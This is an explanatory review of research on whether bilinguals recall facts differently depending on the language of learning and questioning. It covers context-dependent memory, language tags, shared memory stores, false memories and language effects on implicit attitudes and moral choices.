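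This null result is more relevant than the positive one to whether knowledge is unified. The researchers controlled the language of learning and tested the same people on the same facts in both languages, and facts that did not involve numbers seemed to carry over without loss. This finding agrees with Marian and Fausey's result for their whole sample, but not with the Turkish experiment. The difference may arise because people retelling a story must decide what to include and put all of it into words, which is more demanding than answering a question about it.

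In the anecdotes from Fernandez-Duque and colleagues, a phone number came easily only in Romanian and a multiplication table came only in Spanish. Both consist of exact numbers, which may be the kind of fact that depends most on language, so the anecdotes may be a poor guide to how bilinguals recall other facts, such as the capital of France.

Later researchers have mostly studied language-switching costs, the errors or delays that occur when people learn something in one language and use it in another. Saalbach, Eckstein and colleagues (2013), in *When language of instruction and language of application differ*, reported these errors or delays in mathematics learning, and Volmer, Grabner and Saalbach (2018) studied them further. Hahn, Saalbach and colleagues, in *Language-dependent knowledge acquisition*, describe the usual result as slower retrieval rather than lost answers. In arithmetic,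 however, a delayed correct answer could mean either that the student recalled the sum slowly or that they failed to recall it and worked it out again.

Concepts are less open to this objection, because nobody can calculate the meaning of an unfamiliar term. In *Language-switching and retrieval-based learning* (2023), Wußing, Grabner and colleagues used two short German texts to teach 117 adults in Germany and Austria about logic and mathematical functions. One group did everything in German. Another read the texts and practised in German but took the final tests in English. A third read the texts in German, then practised and took the tests in English.

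Both groups that switched did worse. Switching before the practice seemed especially harmful, and more so when people practised by recalling the terms than when they reread the text. The technical terms were nearly the same in both languages (*surjektiv* in German is "surjective" in English), so difficulty translating them does not alone explain the worse results.

However, everyone in the experiment learned the material in German, their stronger language, and was tested in either German or English. Because no group learned in English, a lower score after switching could mean that memory depends on language, or only that a test in English is harder. Wußing and colleagues describe learning in the first language and testing in either the first or the second as the typical design in this research, so the same doubt applies to much of it.

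The finding that recall practice suffered most fits the researchers' explanation that memories are tied to the language of learning. But it also fits the simpler explanation that people gain most from practising recall when they succeed, and presumably succeed less often in their weaker language.

### Recall and recognition

Whether someone can give a fact depends on how a researcher asks for it. In free recall, people write or say whatever they remember, with no cue beyond the topic. In recognition, they see a statement and decide whether it is true. The statement is a cue, so people can recognize facts that they have stored in memory but can't retrieve in free recall.

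Vander Beken and Brysbaert used both kinds of test with 195 Belgian students, native speakers of Dutch with a reasonably good command of English. Each student had seven minutes to study each of two texts of about 250 words, one on the sun and one on sea otters. They then wrote down all they could remember of one text and judged statements about the other as true or false. Half of the students did everything in Dutch and the other half in English.

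Both groups got about 80% right on the true/false test. On free recall, students who worked in English produced 44% of the ideas in the text, and those who worked in Dutch produced 56%. The difference is large (0.86 standard deviations). Poor spelling or grammar did not cause it, because the markers ignored both.

This study measured how much worse students do when they study and are tested in a weaker language. It did not test language-dependent memory, because the text and test were always in the same language. But it does show how the choice of test can change the conclusion. The students working in English would seem to have learned less if tested only by free recall, but just as much if tested only with true/false questions.

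At first, it seemed likely that the students had stored the same information in both languages and just had trouble putting it into English. In a follow-up, Vander Beken, Woumans and Brysbaert tested 155 similar students on true/false statements immediately and then again after a day, a week or a month. If studying in English had left weaker memories, students should have forgotten the English text faster, but they forgot texts in both languages at about the same rate. The researchers thought this suggested the problem might lie in producing English, though they also considered that students might process an English text less deeply.

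*Studying texts in a non-native language*, from the same line of research, tested the first explanation, that students recalled less only because they had trouble writing in English. It added students who read in English but wrote down what they remembered in Dutch. If writing were the only problem, these students should have recalled as much as those who worked entirely in Dutch. Instead, the researchers traced the lower recall to studying in English rather than writing in it. The students apparently took in enough to recognise a statement as true, but not enough, or not in a form organised well enough, to reproduce the text without help.

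That conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison could have hidden a real difficulty in writing English. Students who read in English and wrote in Dutch were writing in their stronger language, but they also had to change languages. If changing languages lowers recall, as it did for the Turkish readers, the two effects could have cancelled each other out. The experiments had no group that read in Dutch and wrote in English, so there is no way to check this by calculating the advantage of reading and writing in the same language.

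It is well established that people do worse at free recall when they study in a second language. Dhaene and Woumans found this again in 100 Dutch-English bilinguals, and also found that a mind map of the text improved recall. Students who studied in English with the map did about as well as students who studied in Dutch without it. The map helped students working in Dutch just as much, so it did not make up for a lack of mental organisation specific to English texts.

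The disadvantage is less certain for shorter answers. *Studying texts in a non-native language* also reports a test with short open questions, which give more of a cue than a blank page. The difference between the languages was in the expected direction but not statistically significant. Most questions people ask each other or a chatbot are more like these than like a request to write down everything one remembers about a topic.

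### How much depends on proficiency?

Fernandez-Duque and colleagues state that matching helps balanced bilinguals most. For facts, the main support for this comes from the ten people in Marian and Fausey's experiment. Marian and Kaushanskaya divided their 20 participants similarly, into those who rated their Mandarin more than a point above their English and the rest. Matching helped both groups about equally. As they point out, the groups may have been too alike to reveal a difference, and nobody in the experiment was better at English than at Mandarin.

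The Turkish experiment had nearly six times as many participants as Marian and Fausey's, and proficiency made no difference there either. That result should probably carry more weight than a claim based on ten people. The claim may still be partly true, since results from language learners are weak evidence about people who have spoken two languages equally well since childhood.

Proficiency could also matter through mental translation, which has little to do with balance. Marian and Kaushanskaya suggest that translation may explain why matching had a weaker effect for answers learned in English. Someone who translated an English fact into Mandarin when they first heard it would have stored it partly in Mandarin. If so, an experimenter can control the language in which a fact is presented but not the language in which the learner stores it.

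It is also unclear how long these effects last. In most of the experiments on taught material, people took the test within minutes or days of learning. According to the University of Graz, Grabner and Saalbach began a project in March 2023 to investigate whether switching costs are stable over time. The costs may fade as people meet the same fact again in other circumstances and in their other language. If so, they may matter for a student with an exam next week but very little for what an adult knows about the world.

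A more decisive experiment would teach many people ordinary facts in both languages, then ask each person to recall every fact in both, varying which language came first so that the same one didn't always benefit from the earlier test. Whenever someone failed to recall a fact, the researchers would ask a true/false question about it in the same language. Spelke and Tsivkin came closest to this with their history and geography lessons, and their students did equally well in either language except on exact numbers.

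## Why would language act as a memory cue?

Suppose someone learned in Mandarin at school about the 1937 fighting at Lugouqiao, and years later a colleague asks them in English where Japan's war began. There are three main explanations for why the lesson might come to mind less easily in English. They may have stored the Mandarin they heard along with the lesson, as they might have stored the look of the classroom, so hearing Mandarin again would help them recall it. They may have stored a record that they learned it in Mandarin, and use that record when deciding what to answer. Or they may keep what they learned in Mandarin separate from what they learned in English.

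These accounts make different predictions. If language is part of the context, a matching language should help about as much as other kinds of context do, and most when the question provides few other cues. If memories are marked by language, people should know which language they learned something in even after forgetting the exact words. If each language has a separate store, people should often fail to answer a question in one language when they learned the answer in the other, even if the question has only one right answer.

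### Language as part of the context

Psychologists have mostly studied context by moving people from one place to another. The best-known experiment is Godden and Baddeley's *Context-Dependent Memory in Two Natural Environments* (1975). Members of a university diving club near Oban, Scotland, listened to lists of 36 words and wrote down what they remembered four minutes later. They did each step either sitting at the water's edge or about 20 feet underwater, and every diver completed all four combinations of learning and recall location. The table shows the average number of words they recalled.

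| Where they learned the words | Recalled on land | Recalled underwater |
|---|---|---|
| On land | 13.5 | 8.6 |
| Underwater | 8.4 | 11.4 |

This is a crossover pattern, with a match advantage of about 4 words:

(13.5 + 11.4)/2 − (8.6 + 8.4)/2 ≈ 4.

Divers who changed places also had to climb in or out of the water before the test, which might have distracted them. To check this, Godden and Baddeley had 16 other divers learn words on land and recall them there, once after sitting still and once after a swim and a dive. They recalled 8.4 words after sitting still and 8.7 after the dive, so moving between places probably did not cause the original result.

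Most context effects are much smaller. Smith and Vela (2001) combined many studies and found an average effect of 0.28 standard deviations, according to *Effects of similarity on environmental context cueing* (Smith, Handy and colleagues, 2014). With scores as spread out as the divers' were, an effect of that size would be a little over one word, rather than four. *Context reinstatement effects in younger and older adults' memory* (2026) analyzed 33 studies with 2,177 participants and found an average effect of 0.32, with no difference between younger and older adults.

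The divers' result has also proved hard to repeat. Murre (2021), in *The Godden and Baddeley (1975) experiment on context-dependent memory*, tested 16 divers in a heated indoor pool and found no advantage for recalling words in the place where they had learned them. They recalled words learned underwater better on land than underwater. Murre (2022) corrected the statistical analysis in an addendum, which showed that the effect of the place of recall did depend reliably on the place of learning, but not in the way that Godden and Baddeley had found.

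Murre's divers did all four combinations in about an hour and a half, whereas the original divers took several days, so his may have confused words from different lists. His pool was also only 1.8 metres deep, and the bottom of a warm pool presumably differs less from the poolside than the seabed does from the shore. He chose 16 divers because he expected an effect as large as the original one. If the true effect is closer to the average for such studies, an experiment with 16 people would usually miss it, so his result is stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one.

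Artificial contexts have given mixed results. *The Use of Virtual Reality In a Replication of Godden and Baddeley* (Bibik, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) reports that virtual environments did not reproduce the divers' result either. In *Reinstating verbal memories with virtual contexts* (2019), 80 people recalled an average of 5.7 words when they saw the same background picture as before and 6.0 when they did not. The data were about 16 times more probable if the pictures had no effect than if they had one.

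Smith and colleagues, however, found a very large effect with short videos. They showed 99 students 30 words, each over its own five-second clip of an everyday scene, such as a kitchen or a basketball game. The students then tried to recall the words while watching more clips. They recalled the most words when they saw the original clip, somewhat fewer when they saw a different few seconds of the same scene, and the fewest when they saw neither.

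In that experiment, each clip was paired with only one word, and the students had few other cues. Both conditions strengthen context effects, according to Smith and colleagues. Because a language is associated with so many memories, cue overload should make it a weak cue on its own. It should matter most when a question contains few other cues. This fits Marian and Kaushanskaya's finding that language mattered more when a question had several right answers, since "name four lakes" narrows the search much less than "name the capital of Sichuan." Prompt words such as "house" also narrow the search very little.

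The 2026 analysis gives another reason to expect a modest effect. Changing the context tended to matter less when the new context was already familiar, and bilinguals are familiar with both languages.

People can also mentally recreate a missing context. Smith and colleagues note that context effects are stronger when this is difficult. A diver back on shore can try to picture the seabed, and a bilingual who hears a question in English can think about it in Spanish. This may explain some of the memories that come to bilinguals in the language they are not speaking. If so, experiments that control only the spoken language will underestimate how much language matters, because participants can think in the other one.

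As a memory cue, language may be more like a state of mind than a place. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues describe it as both an external context, which a person hears, and an internal one. They compare the internal context to intoxication, since people who learn something while drunk remember it more easily when drunk again.

Marian and Kaushanskaya suggest that it is useful for memory to depend on the language in which something was learned, because people are more likely to need information again in the surroundings where they first used it. Someone who learned the names of vegetables at a market in Chengdu will mostly need them when speaking Mandarin. This explanation is plausible, but it applies equally to many other features of the situation, and we cannot tell from it how strong the effect of language should be.

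A different clip of the same scene helped the students, though less than the original clip did. If languages work the same way, a language similar to the original should also help somewhat. Researchers could test this with people who learned a fact in Spanish and speak Portuguese and Finnish equally well. The context account predicts that they would recall the fact more easily in Portuguese.

### Language tags

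A language tag would be a stored mark of the language in which a person learned or heard something, separate from the content and the exact words. Someone might forget every sentence of a conversation about a cousin's divorce and still have a record that the conversation was in Polish.

People might use such a tag to limit their search, looking first for memories with the right tag, or they might use it later to choose between answers that have already come to mind. Marian and Kaushanskaya propose something close to the second use. They suggest that people rely on "additional markings" to choose an answer when several are right, which they don't need to do when only one is. On this view, someone who answers "Pearl Harbor" in English may have thought of Lugouqiao as well.

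There is good evidence that people remember which language they heard or read. Marian and Kaushanskaya cite a study by Walter Kintsch (1970) as finding that bilinguals remember very accurately which language information came in.

*Bilingual Access of Single and Paired Words* (Norvilas, 2019) provides some indirect support. In four experiments, English-Lithuanian bilinguals in Toronto and the Chicago area recalled as many words as they could from lists that were half English and half Lithuanian. Most had learned Lithuanian at home but now spoke English better. They gave a translation instead of the original word only about 2% to 4% of the time. If they had remembered only the meanings and chosen a language at random, about half their answers would have been translations.

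Norvilas then gave them cues for the words, and translations became more common. Translations made up about 4% of the recalled words in the first experiment, which used short lists, and between 11% and 17% in the others. The cues also helped people recall words they had not recalled unaided, and people may have remembered the language of these words less well. If so, a person can sometimes recall what a word meant but be wrong about its language. But even 17% is far below the rate expected from guessing the language at random.

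However, none of this requires a tag. Someone who remembers reading or hearing "nail" can tell from the spelling or sound that the word was in English. Evidence for a separate tag would have to come from cases in which people have forgotten the wording but still know the language, and couldn't have inferred it from where they were or who was speaking. Personal memories rarely meet this last condition. For example, someone who remembers an argument with a grandmother who spoke only Romanian can infer that the argument was in Romanian.

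*Bilinguals have better recall for code-switched information* (Salig, Valdés Kroff and colleagues, 2026) shows that listeners notice the language as they hear it. Code-switching means changing language during a conversation or even a sentence. In the study, 177 Spanish-English bilinguals listened to short stories and conversations and then retold them. Some recordings were in one language, while others were in English with occasional switches into Spanish. Participants recalled about 55% of the details in sentences with a switch, compared with 45% of the other details in the same recordings and 48% of the details in recordings without switches.

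The switched details were not simply easier to remember, because people recalled them no better than other details when the recordings had no switches. Being partly in Spanish did not help either, since participants remembered less from stories entirely in Spanish (42%) than from stories entirely in English (57%).

Salig and colleagues think that bilinguals have learned to treat a switch between languages as a sign that something important is coming, so they listen more carefully. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. People who code-switched more in daily life seemed to benefit more, but only in an unplanned analysis. The researchers also told about half of the participants that the speakers had switched in response to random prompts, and this made no difference to what people recalled.

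Whatever the reason, the study provides little evidence about tags, because the researchers did not ask participants which language each detail had come in. A listener could pay attention because of a switch and soon forget the switch itself. The study also does not measure a match advantage, because participants could retell the recordings in either language.

Tags are therefore possible but unproven. It would help to ask people which language they learned each answer in, and compare the match advantage for answers whose language they get right with the advantage for answers whose language they get wrong. If people use tags to choose their answers, the advantage should disappear when they are wrong about the language, or even favour the language they wrongly believe they used. If language works as a context, the advantage could survive, since a cue can help someone who is unaware of it.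 (People walking into their old school may remember a teacher without knowing which feature of the building reminded them.)

### One store or two?

Bilinguals constantly use one language to talk about what they learned in the other, so their two languages can't have completely separate memory stores, although that would be the simplest explanation of why an answer learned in one language might be hard to recall in the other. When Marian and Kaushanskaya asked questions in English that had two right answers, almost half of the answers people gave were ones they had learned in Mandarin.

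Defenders of the two-store view would have to say that people can get from one store to the other, perhaps by translating the question. This version is much harder to test. It predicts that people will answer more slowly, and sometimes not at all, when the question and the memory are in different languages, but so does any account that treats a matching language as a helpful cue.

The main theories of bilingual memory assume that at least part of the store is shared between languages. Schrauf and colleagues describe Judith Kroll and Erika Stewart's 1994 theory, in which a bilingual has two vocabularies and a single store of concepts. The connections between them change as people learn. An English speaker who has just started Spanish hears *perro* and translates it into "dog" to reach the concept, while a fluent speaker goes from *perro* to the concept directly.

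In Annette de Groot's theory, which Schrauf and colleagues also describe, each word activates a set of features, and a word and its translation may share all of them or only some. "Chair" and its Spanish translation share most of their features, because speakers of both languages sit on similar objects. The words for "poverty" share fewer, since speakers of the two languages may associate poverty with different things.

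Allan Paivio's dual coding theory instead divides memory into verbal and sensory parts. As Fernandez-Duque and colleagues explain it, people remember a dog partly through how dogs look, sound and smell, and partly through the word "dog". A Spanish-English bilingual has a second verbal route through *perro*, and can use one route when the other fails. The sensory information is the same in either language, which suggests that something easy to picture should carry over between languages better than something that consists mostly of words or digits, such as a phone number. This is consistent with Spelke and Tsivkin's finding that memory for exact numbers depended on the language of learning while memory for other facts did not, though they explained it differently.

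Norvilas's experiments test more directly whether the two languages share a store. In the first, 36 people studied English and Lithuanian words one at a time and later saw related words as cues. Someone who had studied "nail" might see "hammer" or its Lithuanian translation, *plaktukas*. If the languages had separate stores, a cue in the other language should have helped less. Instead, people recalled about 7.5 of 18 words with cues in the same language and 8.0 with cues in the other, a difference that was not statistically reliable. A second experiment with longer lists also found no advantage for cues in the same language, even a day later.

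The language of the cue did matter when people studied the words in pairs. In the third experiment, they might see "bed" with "sleep" and later get either "bed" or its Lithuanian translation, *lova*, as a cue for "sleep". On the first test, they recalled about 10.5 of 32 words with the original cues and 8 with translations. The gap was wider (about 9.5 against 5.5) in the fourth experiment, in which people read the pairs but heard the cues, so the look of the original word on the card cannot explain its advantage as a cue.

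Norvilas concludes that pairing one word with another can change what it means to someone. A person who sees "chair" with "cupboard" may imagine standing on the chair to reach a shelf, and the Lithuanian word for "chair" may later bring to mind only something to sit on. This is also encoding specificity, but for a particular word rather than a whole language. Many of his pairs combined English and Lithuanian, and the original English cue still worked well when the word to be recalled was Lithuanian. Recall depended on whether people saw the same cue word as before.

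These results are strong evidence against the idea that bilinguals store the meanings of ordinary words separately for each language. They are weaker evidence against the idea that language acts as a context for memory, because people used both languages throughout each session. When people switch between English and Lithuanian every few seconds, every word on the list has roughly the same context, whereas someone who went to school in China and then worked in Chicago had two much more distinct contexts.

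Explaining how bilinguals understand words is also not enough to explain how they recall facts. Schrauf and colleagues point out that the main theories describe how people get from a word to its meaning. A bilingual may use the same concepts of a capital and of Sichuan in both languages, but still have stored the fact that Chengdu is the capital of Sichuan in a form that is easier to use in Mandarin. Brain imaging would have the same limitation. If "dog" and *perro* produced similar activity in a bilingual's brain, this would suggest a shared meaning, but it would not show whether facts about dogs are equally easy to recall in both languages.

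The shared store may also depend on language. Schrauf and colleagues warn that the vocabulary and grammar of a person's languages may already shape concepts that seem independent of language. If so, some concepts could be common to both languages and others could belong mainly to one, which makes the choice between one store and two too simple.

Language can also affect which details people store. English speakers tend to put the manner of a movement into the verb, as in "Claudia leaped onto the court", while a Spanish speaker would normally say that Claudia entered the court and might add that she was jumping. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues describe a study by Luna Filipović (2022) in which Spanish speakers, including bilinguals, were worse than English monolinguals at recognizing the manner of such movements. A detail that someone never stored is missing whichever language they are tested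 in, so this effect doesn't contribute to the match advantage. Outside the laboratory, however, it could easily be mistaken for evidence that each language has its own memory store.

### How a modest cue can change many answers

Marian and Kaushanskaya asked questions that had two right answers, one learned in Mandarin and one in English. The answers learned in Mandarin made up 72% of the total when they asked in Mandarin and 49% when they asked in English. A change this large does not require two memory stores or even a powerful cue, as simple arithmetic shows.

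Suppose, as an illustration rather than the experimenters' own model, that both answers are in a single store and compete, so that a person gives each one in proportion to its strength. Jeroen Raaijmakers and Richard Shiffrin used a rule of this kind in their 1981 model of how people search memory. If one answer is three times as strong as the other, people give it 75% of the time.

Let *r* be the strength of the answer learned in Mandarin divided by the strength of the answer learned in English, before the language of the question makes any difference. Assume that asking in the language in which someone learned an answer multiplies its strength by *m*. A question in Mandarin then changes the ratio to *r* × *m*, and a question in English changes it to *r*/*m*. The data give

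*r* × *m* = 72/28 ≈ 2.57

*r*/*m* = 49/51 ≈ 0.96.

Multiplying the two equations gives *r*² ≈ 2.47, so *r* is about 1.6. Dividing the first by the second gives *m*² ≈ 2.68, so *m* is also about 1.6. A matching language therefore only has to make an answer about 1.6 times as strong as it would otherwise be.

The effect of the same cue depends on how evenly matched the answers are. The table keeps *m* at 1.64, its value before rounding, and changes only *r*.

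| Strength of the Mandarin answer relative to the English one | Share of Mandarin answers, asked in English | Share of Mandarin answers, asked in Mandarin | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 38% | 62% | 24 points |
| 1.6 to 1 (fits the data) | 49% | 72% | 23 points |
| 10 to 1 | 86% | 94% | 8 points |
| No English answer | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

When two possible answers to a question are about equally strong in memory, strengthening either one slightly changes what many people say. When one is ten times as strong as the other, people usually give it anyway. When there is only one candidate, strengthening it cannot change the answer. A memory store shared by both languages, combined with a modest language cue, can therefore produce large differences in answers to some questions and almost none in answers to others, even though the person has the same information available in both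 languages.

The model fits the two percentages exactly, but it would fit almost any pair, because it has two unknowns, *r* and *m*, to adjust. A better check is whether other questions give a similar *m*. When people were asked in Mandarin to name four examples of something, 77% of their first examples came from Mandarin and 19% from English. When they were asked in English, 44% came from each. By the same calculation, *m* is about 2.0. This is somewhat higher than 1.6, perhaps because a category such as "lakes" gives people few other cues, but with only 20 participants the difference could be chance.

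Schrauf and colleagues suggest that once someone starts recalling in one language, its words and sounds bring up others from the same language. One bilingual woman said that the ending of the Spanish cue word *solito* ("alone"), which can express smallness or affection, made her think of her little nephews. Norvilas's word lists show a similar pattern. When people began by recalling five or more Lithuanian words in a row, 80% of all the words they recalled were Lithuanian, compared with 25% when they began with five or more English words. Part of this gap is inevitable, since the first five words count towards the total, and people who remembered the Lithuanian words better were more likely to start with them.

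Such a chain can't have been the main cause of the language effect in Marian and Kaushanskaya's experiment, because the effect already appeared in the first example. It could matter more in a long interview, where a small initial preference for Russian memories might build up over an hour of speaking Russian.

The estimate of *m* is probably too low for individual questions. The calculation assumes that all questions with two right answers have the same *r*, but on some of them one answer must have come to mind much more easily than the other. Someone who grew up in China may think of Liang Shanbo and Zhu Yingtai long before Romeo and Juliet, whatever the language of the question. If language made little difference on those questions, it must have made a difference of more than 23 points on others to produce the average of 23, and that would take a stronger cue.

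The model also assumes that people always answer, but sometimes they can't think of anything. We can allow for this by treating "nothing comes to mind" as a competitor whose strength doesn't depend on language. Suppose someone has only a weak memory of a single right answer and recalls it half the time when the languages differ. With *m* at 1.64, they would recall it 62% of the time when the languages match. If they recalled it 91% of the time when the languages differ, a match would raise that only to 94%. A modest cue could therefore sometimes make weakly held facts inaccessible in one language, even without a rival answer. For Marian and Kaushanskaya's single-answer questions, which people got right 73% of the time on average, this version predicts a match advantage of roughly ten percentage points, which an experiment as small as theirs could easily have missed.

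We cannot tell from these data whether the store is shared. Two stores would produce the same percentages if people who heard a question in Mandarin searched their Mandarin store first 72% of the time, and people who heard it in English did so 49% of the time. We also cannot tell what *m* represents. A matching language might bring an answer to mind more easily, as the context account says, or people might think of both answers and use a tag to choose between them. The effect could also come partly from what people expected the questioner to want, or from the surroundings in which they had learned their answers.

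A follow-up question would help separate some of these possibilities. After someone answered "Pearl Harbor" in English, the experimenter could ask whether there was another possible answer and time the reply. If people had already thought of both, they should name Lugouqiao almost at once. If they named it only after a pause, the English question had probably made it harder to recall. If they could name it only when asked again in Mandarin, they had been unable to recall it in English.

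## Do bilinguals contradict themselves across languages, or only recall different things?

Suppose a woman answers the same questions in Mandarin and in English, and some of her answers differ. Both answers may be true, such as Lugouqiao in Mandarin and Pearl Harbor in English. She may answer in Mandarin but say "I don't know" in English. Or her answers may contradict each other, for example if she gives her aunt's birth year as 1950 in one language and 1952 in the other.

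A bilingual speaker's answers count against her having a single view of a matter only if they conflict. If she mentions Pearl Harbor in English and Lugouqiao in Mandarin, she may still believe there was fighting at both. If she can't remember something in English, she hasn't taken back what she said about it in Mandarin. But if she gives her aunt's birth year as 1950 in one language and 1952 in the other, and stands by both answers, we can't say how old she thinks her aunt is without specifying the language.

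Most of the differences psychologists have found are not contradictions. Marian and Kaushanskaya saw the largest effects on questions with several right answers, and most errors in Marian and Fausey's experiment were failures to answer. Even a wrong answer in one language doesn't establish a contradiction, because the person might give the same wrong answer in the other.

Some apparent conflicts also arise only because a word is used differently in each language. Many schools in Latin America teach that America is one continent, while schools in the United States teach that North and South America are two. Someone who went to school in Argentina and then moved to Chicago might say in Spanish that there are six continents and in English that there are seven, though they would draw the same map in both languages.

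### The wrong apartment number

Marian (1999), in *Language-Dependent Memory*, describes a bilingual woman who had lived in the United States for over a decade. When someone asked for her apartment number in her native language, she gave the number of her flat in her native country. She quickly corrected herself and explained that the old number had come to mind because of the way the person had asked.

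She could evidently still retrieve the right number after a question in her native language. She also noticed the mistake herself, and she probably didn't believe, even for a moment, that she still lived in the old flat. The language of the question seems to have influenced which number came to mind first, and she then rejected it because she knew where she lived. The old number was the right answer to a very similar question, about where she used to live.

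If the other person had written down the first number and left, they would have had a false answer in one language and presumably a true one in the other. Researchers who record only first responses could mistake slips like this for conflicting beliefs.

However, she was unusually likely to catch this error, because few people are unsure where they live. Someone who gives the wrong date for a battle has less to check it against and might not correct it. Marian uses this single anecdote to illustrate how language might cue memory, not to show how often people contradict themselves.

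### False memories

The Deese/Roediger-McDermott procedure reliably produces false memories. People study a list of related words, such as "fountain", "bridge", "pool", "boat", "swim" and "fish", and many later claim to have seen "water", which was not on the list. With bilinguals, researchers can present the list in English and then ask about *agua*, the Spanish word for water. Someone who claimed to have seen "water" but, when asked about *agua*, denied having seen the word in any language would be contradicting themselves.

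In *False memory in between-language conditions* (2023), Beato, Suarez and colleagues found only six studies that changed the language between the list and the test. One did not report separate results for lists in the first and second language. The table shows how often people falsely recognized the missing words in the other five, one of which included two experiments.

| Participants | What they had to recognize | List in L1, test in L2 | List in L2, test in L1 |
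|---|---|---|---|
| 74 Japanese-English students in Japan | The word and its language | 65% | 69% |
| 30 English-French bilinguals in Canada | The word in the same language | 39% | 25% |
| 20 English-Spanish students in the US | The word in the same language | 38% | 33% |
| 119 English-Spanish students in the US | The word in either language | 87% | 80% |
| 90 Spanish-English students in Spain | The word in the same language | 15% | 15% |
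| 90 Spanish-English students in Spain | The word in either language | 48% | 39% |

The two experiments that asked whether a word had appeared in either language are the most relevant here. In the others, people could falsely remember "water" and still reject *agua* because they thought the list had been in English, so rejecting it would not contradict the false memory.

In the two relevant experiments, people often claimed to have seen a word missing from the list even when the test was in a different language, so false memories cross easily between languages. In the Spanish experiment, they were more common when the list and test were in the same language, but only if that language was Spanish. Some people who accepted a Spanish word might therefore have rejected its English translation, but the test showed each missing word in only one language, so nobody had the chance to give both answers.

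Beato and colleagues conclude that false recognition depends on the language of the list and tends to be more common after lists in the first language. They suggest that words in a person's stronger language bring related ideas to mind more easily. The evidence for this tendency is mixed, because two of the six comparisons do not show it and researchers tested only three of the six for statistical significance. If false recognition does depend on the language of the list, people mostly form the false memory while studying the list and can then make the same mistake in either language.

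A more realistic experiment also found that bilinguals carried errors from one language to the other. Dolgoarshinnaia and Martin-Luengo (2021), in *False Memories in Native and Foreign Languages*, showed 56 Russian-English bilinguals a silent one-minute video of a car robbery. Participants then read two witness reports, one in Russian and one in English, each containing five false details. When tested in Russian, they accepted 32% of these details as part of the video, compared with 21% of false details that were in neither report. They accepted false details from the English report as often as those from the Russian one.

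People had therefore read something in English and then asserted it in Russian. If they had kept a separate account of the robbery in each language, the English report should have had less influence on their answers in Russian. They also attributed about a quarter of the details from each report to the report in the other language. This is some evidence against the idea that people store a reliable language tag with everything they learn, at least for details from two similar texts read one after the other.

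### Self-descriptions and attitudes

Ross, Xun and Wilson (2002), in *Language and the Bicultural Self*, randomly assigned Chinese-born students in Canada to describe themselves in Chinese or English. Those who wrote in Chinese more often mentioned the groups they belonged to, reported lower self-esteem and agreed more with Chinese cultural views.

The self-descriptions are easy to reconcile. A student can be both a daughter and a hard worker, and may mention one in Chinese and the other in English. The lower self-esteem reported in Chinese is more like a conflict, since the same person presumably cannot have both high and low self-esteem. But students may have answered more modestly in Chinese because they expected a Chinese reader to value modesty, and a phrase such as "strongly agree" may not be equally strong in both languages. Each student also answered in only one language, so the study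 compared different people and could not show whether any one student would give contradictory answers in the two languages.

Ogunnaike, Dunham and Banaji (2010), in *The language of implicit preferences*, avoided this last problem by testing the same people in both languages within minutes. They used the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort names and words as quickly as they can with two keys. In one part, for example, Moroccan names share a key with good words and French names with bad words, and in another part the pairing is reversed. People who are faster with the first pairing are said to have an implicit preference for Moroccans.

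In Morocco, 39 people who spoke Arabic and French clearly preferred Moroccan names in Arabic (a score of 0.37) but showed almost no preference in French (0.03). About four in five favored Moroccan names more in Arabic than in French. In an online experiment in the United States, 38 Spanish-English bilinguals slightly preferred Hispanic names in Spanish (0.15) but had no reliable preference in English (−0.09). The researchers excluded 20 of the 59 volunteers in Morocco, some because of power cuts and sandstorms, and 31 of the 69 online.

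People can't easily tailor such fast responses to an audience, which is one reason the researchers chose the test. Translation is a more serious problem. The good words included *paradis* in French and *jannah* in Arabic, which both mean paradise. But *jannah* is the word used in the Quran, so it may be easier to pair with Mohammed than with Jean, regardless of what someone thinks of Moroccans and the French. Ogunnaike and colleagues themselves attribute the effect to associations within each language.

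The associations that the test measures can also differ from what people say. On a French questionnaire, the Moroccan participants said they liked Moroccan people more than French people, although the French version of the test had found no preference. The researchers did not give the questionnaire in Arabic, so we don't know whether the participants would have expressed a different opinion in that language.

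In *Language changes implicit associations between ethnic groups and evaluation in bilinguals*, Danziger and Ward (2010) used the same kind of test with Arab Israeli students. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *A Person’s Language May Influence How He Thinks About Other People*, the students found it easier to associate good words with Arab names than with Jewish names in both languages, but the difference was much smaller in Hebrew. The Jerusalem Post's *New study*, which gives the number of students as 44, reports that the researchers thought it an overstatement to say that language determines thought. They wrote instead about language affecting how accessible certain associations are, which fits the idea that bilinguals have a single store of associations and that language acts as a cue to it.

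Later work suggests that these attitudes may be more stable. The conference abstract *First Language Effect in Implicit Social Cognition* (Morehouse, Banaji and Lehr, 2019) reports that implicit attitudes in 513 bilinguals from three populations aligned with their earliest childhood language.

### Moral choices

*Your Morals Depend on Language* (Costa, Foucart and colleagues, 2014) reported that people were substantially more willing to sacrifice one person to save five when they read moral dilemmas in a foreign language. In one such dilemma, the only way to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. If the same person said in Spanish that pushing the man was wrong and in English that it was right, the two answers would conflict, though about morality rather than fact.

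The average effect across studies is small. *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) combined 46 samples with a total of 9,672 participants and found an effect of 0.23 standard deviations. The effect was 0.32 for dilemmas that require harming someone in person, such as the footbridge dilemma, but was not reliable for dilemmas that require harming someone at a distance, such as by diverting the trolley with a switch. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review of research on moral dilemmas, cites a meta-analysis in which even the effect for personal dilemmas was below the usual threshold for a small effect.

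The most recent test, *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions* (Hu, Martín-Luengo and Navarrete, 2026), found no effect of language on moral choices. The researchers wrote down their predictions and methods in advance, then gave 24 dilemmas to 150 native English speakers fluent in Spanish, who read them in either English or Spanish. Those who read in Spanish took longer, felt less sure and changed their minds more often, but were no more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. A second experiment with 121 people also found no effect on moral choices.

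Hu and colleagues suspect that journals have published too many positive results, which would also inflate the averages in meta-analyses. However, their own participants may have been too fluent to show the effect. The meta-analysis *Not all bilinguals are the same* (Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura, 2022) found that people with higher proficiency were less likely to choose the sacrifice, but another, *The foreign language effect on decision-making* (Circi and Russo, 2021), found that proficiency made no difference. Hu and colleagues' second experiment is also weaker evidence than their first because it used impersonal dilemmas, where an effect is less likely.

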